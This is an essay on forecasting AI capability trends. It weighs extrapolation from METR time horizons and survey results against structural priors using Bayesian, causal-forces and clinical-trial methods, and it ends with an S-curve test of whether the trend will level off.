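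The time-horizon forecasts are the most useful ones here, because they can be compared with two extrapolations. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the 80% horizon stood at 1.5 hours, with 8.4 months of the year left. Continuing at METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months gives

$$1.5 \times 2^{8.4/7} \approx 3.4 \text{ hours}$$

and continuing at one doubling every four months gives about 6.4 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Whatever reasoning they used, their answers match the older, slower trend almost exactly. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had forecast 6 hours for the end of the year, and in October that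 still looked on track.

Todd's explanation of his misses amounts to a test of giving the recent trend a 50% weight. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last or revert to the earlier pace, so many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend, and the forecasts were too low. He also misjudged the size of gains near the bottom of a score's range, where going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He had treated it like going from 10% to 12%. He says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. This is one person's account of a handful of forecasts, but it is unusually specific about what went wrong.

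The panel also now expects AI to have a larger impact by 2040. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average expected impact rose by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters, who had started lower. On this scale, 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 is a technology of the century. Most individuals changed their answer by less than a point.

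In February 2026, one LEAP question was about when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasting. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, and the median expert said 2030. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes one superforecaster who argued that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard for AI". By July several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Parity falls short of beating them, so the 2028 forecast has not yet failed. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human scores date from 2024 and that AI systems are now answering different questions. The institute accepts that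 this makes the comparison less reliable over time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

### A forecast that was too fast

*AI 2027* roughly took the trend and added some acceleration, which would be an appealing approach if every AI forecast had been too slow. Its scenario has AI automating AI research during 2027, and it contains enough numbers for its authors to grade it.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated a "pace of progress" for each prediction, where 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. On SWE-Bench Verified, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

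The overall figure depends on choices that the authors explain. Averaging the 15 predictions would have given 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category instead. Their time-horizon grade was 1.04 when they compared reality with their model's central trajectory, and 0.66 when they compared it with their published graph, which contained an error.

In August 2026 they graded the scenario again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, gives a range of 70% to 90%, with a central figure of 75%. Part of the change may come from dropping the old predictions about benchmarks and computing power. The largest miss was a political prediction about how prominent AI would become in public opinion.

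Then in November METR published an estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate that if METR is right, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their own model, from less than three months earlier, implied less than a 4% chance of this. The estimate is one indicator and not a full regrading, but it puts progress ahead of the scenario on its central mechanism, when in February progress was running at two-thirds of the scenario's pace. That is a reason not to be very confident about adjusting a trend in either direction.

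### When knowledge of causes should override a trend

The record of AI forecasts is too short to show when a structural prior should outweigh direct data, but research on economic and demographic forecasting has a longer one. Armstrong and Collopy (1993), in *Causal Forces*, tested a simple way of using knowledge about causes to decide whether to extrapolate.

A "causal force" is the overall direction in which the known causes should push a series. Armstrong and Collopy use five categories:

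- **Growth** forces push a series up whatever it has been doing lately. Their example is sales of a product in a favourable market, when the firm is trying to sell more.
- **Decay** forces push it down, as efficiency gains do to production costs.
- **Supporting** forces push it further in its current direction. House prices may be an example, if buyers chase rising prices and flee falling ones.
- **Opposing** forces push against the current direction. When too many staff leave, an employer raises pay.
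- **Regressing** forces pull it towards an average, such as the usual share of births that are boys.

Their rule is not to extrapolate a trend that runs against the causal forces. They compared two forecasts for $h$ periods ahead:

$$\text{trend: } \hat{y}_{t+h} = \ell_t + h\,b_t \qquad\qquad \text{no change: } \hat{y}_{t+h} = y_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the latest value, $\ell_t$ is a smoothed estimate of the current level, and $b_t$ is a smoothed estimate of the recent change per period. The trend forecast uses Holt's exponential smoothing, a standard method.

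They began with 126 annual series from the M-Competition, a contest between forecasting methods. In 20 of them, the trend ran against the causal forces. For those series, switching to a forecast of no change cut the median error by 18% one year ahead (from 8.3% to 6.8%) and by 40% six years ahead (from 19.9% to 11.9%). They then tried the rule on Chinese epidemics, product sales, US Navy staffing, and a further set of economic and demographic series, where it cut error by 17% for short-range forecasts and 43% for long-range ones. But in the 84 M-Competition series where the trend and the forces agreed, extrapolating the trend had about half the error of assuming no change.

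Knowing the causes improved forecasts only when the causes were clear. The two researchers classified every series separately, and one of them did it again about three months later. They counted a causal force as unclear if they disagreed, if the second attempt differed from the first, or if either was unsure. In a separate test with a more elaborate forecasting system, adding causal forces cut the median six-year error by 14% for the 79 clear series and made forecasts slightly worse for the 25 unclear ones, though the latter difference wasn't statistically significant. AI forecasters could copy this procedure with little effort by asking a colleague to write down independently which way the causes should push, and repeating the exercise a few months later. If the answers differ, the prior shouldn't override direct data.

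For AI, the rule mostly favours the trend. Companies are competing and spending heavily to make models more capable, which is close to Armstrong and Collopy's example of a growth force. The prior that "growth must soon level off" predicts a smaller rise, so it doesn't oppose the direction of the trend and gives no reason to switch to a no-change forecast.

The epidemics are the closest parallel to the argument about levelling off. An epidemic must end, and its causal forces switch from growth to opposition along the way. Armstrong and Collopy relied on the data rather than theory to decide when that switch had happened, waiting until the series had started to bend, with each change smaller than the one before. From then on, a forecast of no change had a median long-range error of 72%, compared with 133% for the trend forecast. An AI forecaster who followed their example would keep extrapolating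 until the measured growth rate had fallen, even while certain that it must fall one day, and would therefore be late to every turning point.

When different forces act on different parts of a series, it can help to forecast the parts separately. *Decomposition by Causal Forces* (Armstrong, 2005) found that this more than halved the error for nine series that fully or partly met its conditions for using the method, and had little effect on three that did not. A forecaster could split AI progress into spending on computing power and how efficiently developers use it. An argument that investors will run out of money would then lower only the spending forecast.

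This research can guide AI forecasters, but it didn't directly test AI forecasting. The M-Competition series were annual and had a median of 21 observations, while METR's time horizons go back only to 2019. Armstrong and Collopy were testing their own rule, and they classified the forces themselves using only general knowledge. In the later tests, 688 of the 943 short-range forecasts came from the Navy data, where they assumed that every trend ran against the forces. *Rule-Based Forecasting*, a later review by Armstrong, Adya and Collopy, finds that the wider method works best with good, relevant knowledge of the subject, a well-behaved series, a strong trend and a distant forecast date. Without those conditions, it neither helped nor hurt.

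### Problems with the record

The AI results look overwhelming if each miss counts as a separate piece of evidence. They shouldn't, for several reasons.

The way people choose questions affects the verdict. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five. Four had failed, including predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth, an olympiad gold medal, came true. Someone who read only the ledger would conclude that people overestimate AI. Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that assuming their six-month promises would take six to 18 months would have worked fairly well. The ledger and Todd can both be right, because boasts by famous people and medians from a panel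 are different samples.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline also biases the tally toward underestimates. If a forecaster predicts $90 billion of revenue by December and the figure passes $100 billion in July, the forecast is already too low, whereas a forecast that is too high can't be proven wrong until December. Todd thinks his own median forecast of $225 billion for the revenue of leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may prove too optimistic, but in October it was still unresolved. The LEAP results on programming and time horizons have this problem too, but those results are so far ahead of schedule that the bias can't explain all of the gap.

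Most importantly, the misses are not independent. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, time horizons and revenue all rose quickly over the same two years, largely because the same few companies' models improved. A forecaster who did not foresee that one acceleration would have missed on all four. The same applies to the AI Digest survey for 2025, which covers part of the same period.

Finally, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People who gave AI progress a higher probability in 2022 have therefore earned some trust about next year's benchmarks, but not yet about extinction.

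### A default weight

One way to turn such a record into a number is Laplace's rule of succession. If the trend has beaten the structural prior in $s$ of $n$ independent conflicts, the probability that it will win the next one is

$$w = \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

With no record, this gives 50%. The four AI outcomes from the tournament and the five rows of the more recent table are closely connected, so it is more reasonable to count them as two episodes, the progress between 2022 and 2024 and the faster progress since then. Two wins out of two give 75%, whereas counting nine separate wins would give 10/11, or 91%. If SWE-Bench Verified, where forecasters overestimated progress in 2025, counts as a third episode that went the other way, the result is 60%.

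I would give the recent trend a weight of 75% and the structural prior 25%. The choice of two episodes is a judgement, and weights from 60% to 85% for the trend seem defensible. A weight of 95% is not defensible, because it would need far more independent cases than anyone has.

For a yes-or-no question, the forecaster estimates the answer twice, once assuming that the trend continues and once assuming that the prior is right, and then combines the two:

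$$P = 0.75\,p_{\text{trend}} + 0.25\,p_{\text{prior}}$$

Suppose we were forecasting in April 2026 whether the 80% time horizon would reach five hours by the end of the year. Four-month doublings would give 6.4 hours, so $p_{\text{trend}}$ might be 75%. A return to seven-month doublings would give 3.4 hours, so $p_{\text{prior}}$ might be 15%. With a 25% weight on the structural prior, the combined forecast is 60%. With a 75% weight, it would be 30%.

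The default applies to forecasts of measured AI capabilities and AI company revenue up to about two years ahead, when the forecaster has a current baseline and has not yet tested the prior's mechanism. A theory that progress is about to accelerate beyond the recent trend should also start at 25%, given how the forecasts in *AI 2027* did in their first year. When several people's forecasts are available, their median is a better choice than the most persuasive person's forecast.

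The weight shouldn't be used to forecast one quantity from the trend in another. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, even though benchmarks rose faster than they expected. For employment, the relevant trend is in employment data. The weight also doesn't apply to technologies that have barely been deployed, because a few early data points make a poor trend, and the carbon-capture forecasts are a warning against optimism.

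On catastrophe questions, the tournament's simple rules scored well by predicting that rare events wouldn't happen, which isn't evidence that their probability is zero. Almost all of these scored questions test theoretical priors about how fast AI will improve. Very few are about whether a company will delay a release or a regulator will step in, so a forecaster should base the starting weight for those claims on what the organisation has done before.

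## Calculating how far the data should move the forecast

A forecaster with a starting weight still has to combine the prior with the data when they differ. If both are rough estimates of the same quantity, averaging them makes sense. If they come from rival accounts of how companies or technologies behave, usually at most one account is right, and the forecaster should shift probability between the accounts as evidence comes in. Averaging them is an easy mistake and can produce a forecast that neither account supports.

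The examples about benchmark scores below use invented numbers.

### Averaging by precision

Suppose a forecaster's structural prior points to a best score of 50 on some benchmark at the end of next year, with a standard deviation of 10. If their errors follow a bell curve, they expect the score to fall within 10 points of 50 about two-thirds of the time. Extrapolating the trend gives 78, with a standard deviation of 8.

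Let $\theta$ be the eventual score. To apply Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the two bell curves:

$$p(\theta)\;\propto\;\exp\left(-\frac{(\theta-50)^2}{2\times 10^2}\right)\times\exp\left(-\frac{(\theta-78)^2}{2\times 8^2}\right)$$

The product is another bell curve. Its peak is where the slope of the combined exponent is zero:

$$\frac{\theta-50}{10^2}+\frac{\theta-78}{8^2}=0$$

Solving for $\theta$, and writing $m$ for a mean and $s$ for a standard deviation with subscripts for prior and trend, gives the general formula:

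$$\hat\theta=\frac{m_p/s_p^2+m_t/s_t^2}{1/s_p^2+1/s_t^2}\qquad\qquad \frac{1}{s^2}=\frac{1}{s_p^2}+\frac{1}{s_t^2}$$

Each estimate gets a weight proportional to its *precision*, $1/s^2$. Here the prior has a precision of 0.0100 and the trend 0.0156, so the trend gets 61% of the weight. The combined forecast is about 67, with a standard deviation of 6.2.

The formula squares the standard deviations, so the weights are sensitive to them. Halving the prior's standard deviation to 5 would cut the trend's weight to 28% and lower the forecast to 58. Forecasters should therefore base standard deviations on the size of past errors, not on how sure they feel.

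The formula also assumes that the two errors are independent, which is doubtful if the forecaster had already seen the trend when forming the prior. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the trend would be 71%, and the combined standard deviation would be 7.6.

### Why the average can be wrong

The combined standard deviation doesn't depend on how far apart the two estimates are. It would still be 6.2 if the trend estimate had been 52 or 98. A gap of almost 50 points between the two estimates should normally make a forecaster less confident, but this formula always makes them more confident than either estimate would alone.

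Suppose now that the prior comes from a belief that developers won't publish their best results, while the trend forecast assumes that they will. These are rival accounts. If the forecaster gives the trend account a probability of 61%, the same as its weight in the average, the chance of a score above 75 is

$$0.61\times 65\% + 0.39\times 1\% \approx 40\%$$

The averaged forecast, with its mean of 67 and standard deviation of 6.2, gives only a 10% chance that the score passes 75. Someone who plans to add safeguards if it does would prepare very differently depending on which of the two probabilities they used.

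A forecaster should therefore use the default weight of 75% for the trend to mix two forecasts, and not to average two point estimates.

### Checking for prior-data conflict

A *prior-data conflict* exists when the data would be very surprising if the prior were right. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, measure the surprise by asking how often the prior would produce data at least as improbable as the data that arrived. For two bell curves, this means dividing the gap by the standard deviation that the gap should have:

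$$z=\frac{|m_t-m_p|}{\sqrt{s_p^2+s_t^2}}=\frac{28}{\sqrt{164}}\approx 2.19$$

A gap this large or larger would occur about 3% of the time if the prior were right. Dividing by the prior's standard deviation alone would give 2.8 standard deviations and a probability of 0.5%, which exaggerates the conflict because it ignores the error in the trend forecast.

One of their examples is a prior centered on a success rate of around 20%, with little probability above 50%. Nine successes in ten attempts would have a surprise probability of about 0.0001, indicating a clear conflict between the prior and the data. One success in ten would have a surprise probability of 0.74, which gives no sign of conflict.

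Evans and Moshonov designed the formula for measurements, but a trend forecast of next year's score is a prediction, so its standard deviation has to account for the chance that the trend breaks. A forecaster who uses only the scatter of past points around the line will find too many conflicts between the prior and the data.

A surprising result can also come from bad data. In 1980, the statistician George Box proposed comparing the data with what the prior and the model of the data jointly predict, but a mismatch doesn't show which of them is wrong. Evans and Moshonov check the model of the data first, and test the prior only if the model passes. For an AI benchmark, that means checking that the baseline is current and that the score followed the question's rules before concluding that the prior is wrong.

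No data can conflict with a sufficiently vague prior, since $z$ shrinks towards zero as $s_p$ grows. "Growth will slow at some point" avoids conflict because it is so vague, which also makes it useless for forecasting next year.

Evans and Moshonov think it is hard to justify adjusting the prior just to remove a conflict with the data. They would rather collect more data, because the prior's influence fades as data accumulate. If better measurement halved the trend's standard deviation to 4, the conflict would be clearer (a probability of about 1%) but would matter less, because the trend would have 86% of the weight. The forecast would then be 74.

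When more data aren't available, they suggest comparing the answer with the one from an uninformative prior, and ignoring the conflict if the difference is too small to matter. In this example the answers are 67 and 78, which is a difference that matters to someone who has to act at 75, but not to someone who has to act at 40.

### Heavy-tailed priors

Part of the problem is the shape of the bell curve, which gives almost no probability to large errors. A *heavy-tailed* prior, such as the Cauchy distribution, gives them more. The Cauchy can match the middle of a bell curve but falls off much more slowly in the tails.

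The table combines each kind of prior with three possible trend forecasts. Both priors are centred on 50 and have half their probability between about 43 and 57. Each trend forecast has a standard deviation of 8.

| Trend forecast | Combined forecast, bell-curve prior | Combined forecast, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 55 | 54 |
| 78 | 67 | 72 |
| 98 | 79 | 95 |

The Cauchy prior affects the forecast slightly more than the bell curve does when the trend is close to the prior, but it has almost no effect when the trend is far away.

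*Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) tests this on a well-known baseball dataset. The task is to predict 18 players' batting averages (the share of attempts that end in a hit) for the rest of the 1970 season from their first 45 attempts. Roberto Clemente averaged 0.400 over those attempts, and the group averaged 0.265. A bell-curve prior moved every player's forecast about four-fifths of the way to the group average, which gave Clemente 0.290. A Cauchy prior gave him 0.314, closer to his actual average of 0.346 for the rest of the season.

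Widening the bell curve would not have solved this, because it would have reduced the pull on every player by the same proportion, including the ordinary players who had only been lucky.

Across all 18 players, though, the Cauchy prior cut the mean squared error by only 5%. Frank Howard started at 0.356 and then batted 0.276, so the bell-curve forecast of 0.282 was better than the Cauchy forecast of 0.291. Nobody knows in advance whether a player with an exceptional start will turn out like Clemente or like Howard. Ignoring the group altogether produced 3.5 times the error of the bell-curve prior.

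In a 2009 paper on clinical trials, Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi argue that people often know where to centre a prior and how wide to make it, but very little about its tails. Yet the tails determine the answer when the prior and data conflict. A forecaster can estimate the tails by asking how likely the prior is to be wrong by more than 30 points. The bell curve in this example implies 0.3% and the Cauchy prior implies 14%. Someone who answers 5% should use a curve with tails between those two.

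Heavy tails can also reduce the data's influence. If the forecaster gives heavy tails to the *measurement* rather than the prior, the calculation treats an extreme score as a probable error and largely ignores it. That is reasonable for a benchmark with a history of faulty scores, but it is also a way to explain away inconvenient results, so the forecaster should decide which one gets heavy tails before seeing the score. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution*, review 50 years of work on heavy-tailed models and find that the proofs don't yet cover models as complicated as those people use in practice.

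### Mixture priors from clinical trials

Medical statisticians face a similar choice when they test a new drug. Earlier trials have shown how patients fare without it, so the statisticians could use those results and recruit fewer patients for the new control group. But if patients or their care have changed since then, the old results will be misleading.

Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information*, build a prior from the past trials and mix it with a vague one:

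$$p(\theta)=(1-w)\,p_{\text{informative}}(\theta)+w\,p_{\text{vague}}(\theta)$$

The weight $w$ is the probability, stated in advance, that the past data don't apply to the new trial. When the new data arrive, Bayes' rule updates the weight as well as the estimate:

$$w'=\frac{w\,f_{\text{vague}}}{w\,f_{\text{vague}}+(1-w)\,f_{\text{informative}}}$$

where each $f$ is how probable the new data were under that part of the prior.

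In the benchmark example, suppose the forecaster puts 80% weight on the original prior and 20% on a vague one, also centred on 50 but with a standard deviation of 30. A trend forecast of 78 is three times as probable under the vague prior as under the original, so the vague prior's weight rises from 20% to 43% and the combined forecast is 71 instead of 67. If the trend forecast had been 52, the vague prior would have lost weight and the original would have kept nearly all its influence.

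Making the vague part as wide as possible backfires. With a standard deviation of 1,000, it spreads most of its probability over impossible scores and gives 78 a lower probability than the original prior does. Its weight falls to about 3%, and the forecast returns to 67. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) describes this effect, known as Lindley's paradox. Schmidli and colleagues' remedy is a vague part that contains about as much information as a single observation. That helps, but *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) shows that the result then depends heavily on where the statistician centres the vague part. An AI forecaster should choose a vague part that covers the scores they would consider possible if their theory were worthless.

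Researchers also disagree about how to choose $w$. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) describes a rule that is applied after the data arrive and adds just enough of the vague prior to raise the surprise probability to 5%. In the benchmark example, this takes a weight of only 6% and moves the forecast to 68 or 69. The rule prevents wishful thinking in the choice of $w$, but it adjusts the prior to remove its conflict with the data, which Evans and Moshonov consider hard to justify.

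The US Food and Drug Administration leans towards deciding beforehand. Under its draft guidance of January 2026, companies that borrow past data should justify the borrowing, specify it in advance and protect against conflict between the old data and the new, for example by discounting the old data and testing how much the result depends on the prior (Ji, 2026, *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*).

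*Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials* shows a good way to do that last part. The question was whether adult results for an asthma drug, which roughly halved the rate of attacks, also applied to adolescents. The analysis varied the weight on the adult data from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, so readers could find the result for whatever weight they thought right. AI forecasters could publish the same kind of table, so that people who disagree about a structural prior could at least see whether their disagreement matters to the forecast.

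### When the prior is a yes-or-no claim

Many institutional priors are yes-or-no claims, and then the calculation is easier. Suppose a forecaster is 70% confident that companies will withhold high scores. They expect a best public score of 50 if companies do withhold and 78 if they don't, so their mean forecast is

$$0.7\times 50+0.3\times 78\approx 58$$

Before any results come out, the forecaster also judges that each published high score is four times as likely if companies don't withhold as if they do. The likelihood ratio for withholding is therefore 1/4, so each publication divides the odds of withholding by four.

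| Evidence | Odds of withholding | Probability of withholding | Mean forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2.33 | 70% | 58 |
| One published high score | 0.58 | 37% | 68 |
| Two published high scores | 0.15 | 13% | 74 |

Two publications are enough to turn a fairly confident belief into an unlikely one, without either of them proving anything.

A lack of publications is also evidence. A forecaster who is 70% confident of withholding might put the probability of a publication by June at 80% without withholding and 20% with it. If nothing is published by then, their confidence should rise to 90%. If the two probabilities were 40% and 10%, their ratio would still be four to one, but the forecaster's confidence should rise only to 78%. So the forecaster needs to write down both probabilities, not just their ratio.

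The table assumes that the two publications are independent once we know whether companies withhold. Often they won't be. Both might come from the same company, or a government testing programme might have published them together. What the forecaster needs for the second publication is its likelihood ratio *given the first*:

- If the second was certain to follow the first either way, its ratio is 1. The belief stays at 37% and the mean forecast at 68.
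- If, after the first, the second had a 90% chance without withholding and a 60% chance with it, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5. The belief drops to 28% and the mean forecast rises to 70.

Two scores from one developer in the same month are probably close to the first case. A score from a competitor with a record of secrecy could justify the full factor of four.

The mean forecast in the table is useful for tracking the update, but it is a bad summary of what the forecaster expects. After one publication, they think the score will probably be near 78 but might be near 50. If they could predict the score with a standard deviation of 4 points once they knew what companies would do, the chance of it landing within five points of the mean, 68, would be about 7%, compared with about 50% for 78 and 29% for 50.

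Reporting "68" would therefore hide both of the outcomes worth preparing for. A better report would give a 63% chance that companies publish, with a score around 78, and a 37% chance that they don't, with a score around 50. The mean is the right number for someone whose loss grows with the square of the error, but most decisions about AI risk depend instead on whether something passes a threshold.

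### Letting past data choose the weight

Economists can use the data to determine how much weight a forecast should give to theory and how much to the data. *Priors from General Equilibrium Models for VARs* (Del Negro and Schorfheide, 2003) introduced this method to forecast US output growth, inflation and interest rates.

Their theory is a small mathematical model of an economy with households, firms and a central bank. Their data-driven alternative is a *vector autoregression*, a set of equations that predicts each of three variables from the past four quarters of all three. It makes few assumptions, but each equation has 13 coefficients to estimate from 80 quarters of data, so the equations easily fit noise rather than real patterns.

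Del Negro and Schorfheide in effect use the theoretical model to generate artificial data, add these to the real data, and estimate the equations on both. One number, $\lambda$, sets the ratio of artificial to real observations. At $\lambda=0$ the forecaster ignores the theory, and as $\lambda$ goes to infinity the equations come to obey it exactly. In the simplest case, where theory and data each supply one estimate of the same number and their observations are equally noisy,

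$$\text{combined estimate}=\frac{\lambda\times\text{theory}+\text{data}}{1+\lambda}$$

This is precision weighting again, where $\lambda$ is the ratio of the prior's precision to the data's. In the benchmark example, $\lambda$ was 0.64.

To choose $\lambda$, they try a range of values and keep the one that makes the observed data most probable. They repeat this before each forecast, using only the data in that forecast's 80-quarter sample, so the choice can't benefit from hindsight. The chosen value is usually around 0.6, which adds 48 artificial quarters to the 80 real ones, so 37.5% of the observations come from the theory.

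They tested the method on forecasts from 1975 to 1997. The table shows how much the method reduced the typical (root mean square) error compared with the same equations without any prior, and with the "Minnesota prior", a statistical rule of thumb that pulls the equations' forecasts towards roughly no change.

| Variable | Against no prior, 1 quarter ahead | Against no prior, 4 years ahead | Against Minnesota prior, 1 quarter ahead | Against Minnesota prior, 4 years ahead |
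|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 17% | 19% | 1% | 22% |
| Inflation | 8% | 13% | 2% | 10% |
| Interest rate | 7% | 6% | −8% | 2% |

Adding theory clearly produced better forecasts than using the data alone. Compared with the Minnesota prior, it improved short-run forecasts only slightly, and it made interest-rate forecasts worse up to two and a half years ahead. It improved long-run forecasts of output and inflation much more. Del Negro and Schorfheide didn't test the differences for statistical significance, and they warn that the results are specific to their model and variables.

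As they increased $\lambda$, overall accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply as they approached theory alone. Long-run forecasts benefited from more theory than short-run ones did. Later work builds on that difference. Sims (2016), in *Making Macro Models Behave Reasonably*, extends the method so that an economist can trust a theory more about the long run than about the next few quarters. *Priors for the Long Run* reports substantially better forecasts from a prior that uses only the theory's long-run predictions.

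Theory can also help when policy changes, because past data contain no examples of the new policy. Using data up to 1979, Del Negro and Schorfheide tried to predict what would happen once the US central bank responded more strongly to inflation. They got the later variability of inflation about right, but missed a fall in the variability of output. This wasn't a pure forecast, because they had taken the size of the policy change from later data.

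AI forecasters can't copy the selection step very well. Even with 80 quarters of data, values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 2 fitted about equally well, so the theory's share could have been anywhere from a third to two-thirds. METR's time horizons cover far fewer years, and most structural priors about AI aren't precise enough to generate artificial data. For now, forecasters have to use a default weight from past conflicts between priors and data instead. The upside-down U is still a reason to give both the prior and the trend some weight, and the results by horizon suggest giving the prior more weight for more distant forecast dates.

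### An example from epidemic risk

These calculations matter most when data about an AI capability are used to forecast a catastrophe. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The respondents estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI reached various capabilities.

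| Condition | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of experts on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI gives half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory ability | 1.25% |
| The same ability, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards are protections against misuse of AI models, and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic genetic material screen customers and orders.

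The last two rows let a forecaster put an institutional prior into the risk estimate. If they think the safeguards are 80% likely in a world where AI has given non-experts this ability, the annual risk is

$$0.8\times 0.4\%+0.2\times 1.25\%=0.57\%$$

If they think the safeguards are only 30% likely, the estimated risk is about 1.0%. Every ten points of confidence in the safeguards lower it by 0.085 percentage points, so evidence on whether companies keep their safeguards directly affects this forecast. Combining the 0.4% with the 1.5% from the troubleshooting test would be a mistake, because the 0.4% and the 1.5% belong to different scenarios. It would give 0.62% and 1.17%. The results are also approximate, because a group's medians don't have to be consistent with each other the way one person's probabilities do.

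The baseline already reflects expectations about AI progress. Someone who gave 0.3% as the baseline and 1.5% for AI that matches the experts could not consistently think such AI more than 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Most respondents thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025.

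Taken at face value, the respondents' answers then imply a risk of 1.5%, five times the baseline, without any new argument about epidemics. But the test is a proxy for practical help, and an expert who learns that AI has passed it years earlier than expected might reasonably conclude that the test was easier or less relevant than they had thought.

In 2025, Active Site, a non-profit, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices tried to complete laboratory tasks over eight weeks, with or without AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

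So forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about today's models. It is still a reason not to move the forecast all the way to 1.5% on the test result alone.

Parry and colleagues surveyed the forecasters again after the trial, and 65 replied. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also said what their estimate would be if the trial were repeated with newer models and 25% of the novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. The median answer was 0.7%.

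## Testing a theory that says the trend will stop

A common theoretical prior about AI is that exponential growth must soon level off. Nobody disputes that it will level off eventually, so only the timing is worth testing. METR's time horizons allow a test, because in February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave dates for the leveling off, and METR has since measured several newer AIs.

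### How METR gets the trend

The trend depends on how long people take to do METR's tasks. As Nguyen and Fithian explain, about four professionals usually attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid timing and uses an expert's estimate instead. The gaps are worst for long tasks. METR (2026) reports that it timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its current set, Time Horizon 1.1.

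The 50% horizon that METR calculates from these times averages over very uneven results. METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third.

To get the trend, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

$$\log h = \beta_0 + \beta_1 d \qquad\qquad \text{doubling time} = \frac{\log 2}{\beta_1}$$

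where $h$ is an AI's horizon and $d$ its release date. *How to game the METR plot* argues that this line is close to automatic. METR mostly adds models that it expects to set a record, and with a logistic fit, solving one more task lengthens the horizon by roughly enough to stay on trend. That may explain why new points rarely fall far below the line, but it can't explain the doubling time. The release date plays no part in estimating a horizon, so if the same models had come out half as often, the doubling time would have been twice as long.

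### An S-curve with a turning point

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, replaces the exponential with an S-curve:

$$h(d)=\gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d+\delta_2)\qquad\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{e^x}{1+e^x}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the ceiling, $\delta_1$ sets how steep the curve is, and $\delta_2$ sets when it rises. The curve climbs fastest at its turning point. Ge and colleagues fitted it to 15 record-setting AIs, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fit put the turning point at 6 June 2025, which had already passed. METR had also tried an S-curve and dismissed an early plateau because that curve's turning point lay far in the future.

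An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. OpenAI's o3, released that April, had a horizon of 94 minutes in METR's data at the time, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had one of 109 minutes. The fit therefore implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes, or between three and four hours.

The paper also offers a reason to expect a plateau. Until 2024, language models improved mainly because companies made them larger and trained them on more data. With o1, OpenAI began training models to reason step by step before answering. Ge and colleagues treat the two kinds of progress as separate technologies whose effects multiply:

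$$h=\gamma_1\,B(d)\,\bigl[1+\gamma_2\,R(d)\bigr]$$

$B$ is base ability and $R$ is reasoning ability, which counts only for models trained to reason. Each is modeled as an S-curve. Base ability reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning ability was projected to reach its own on 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

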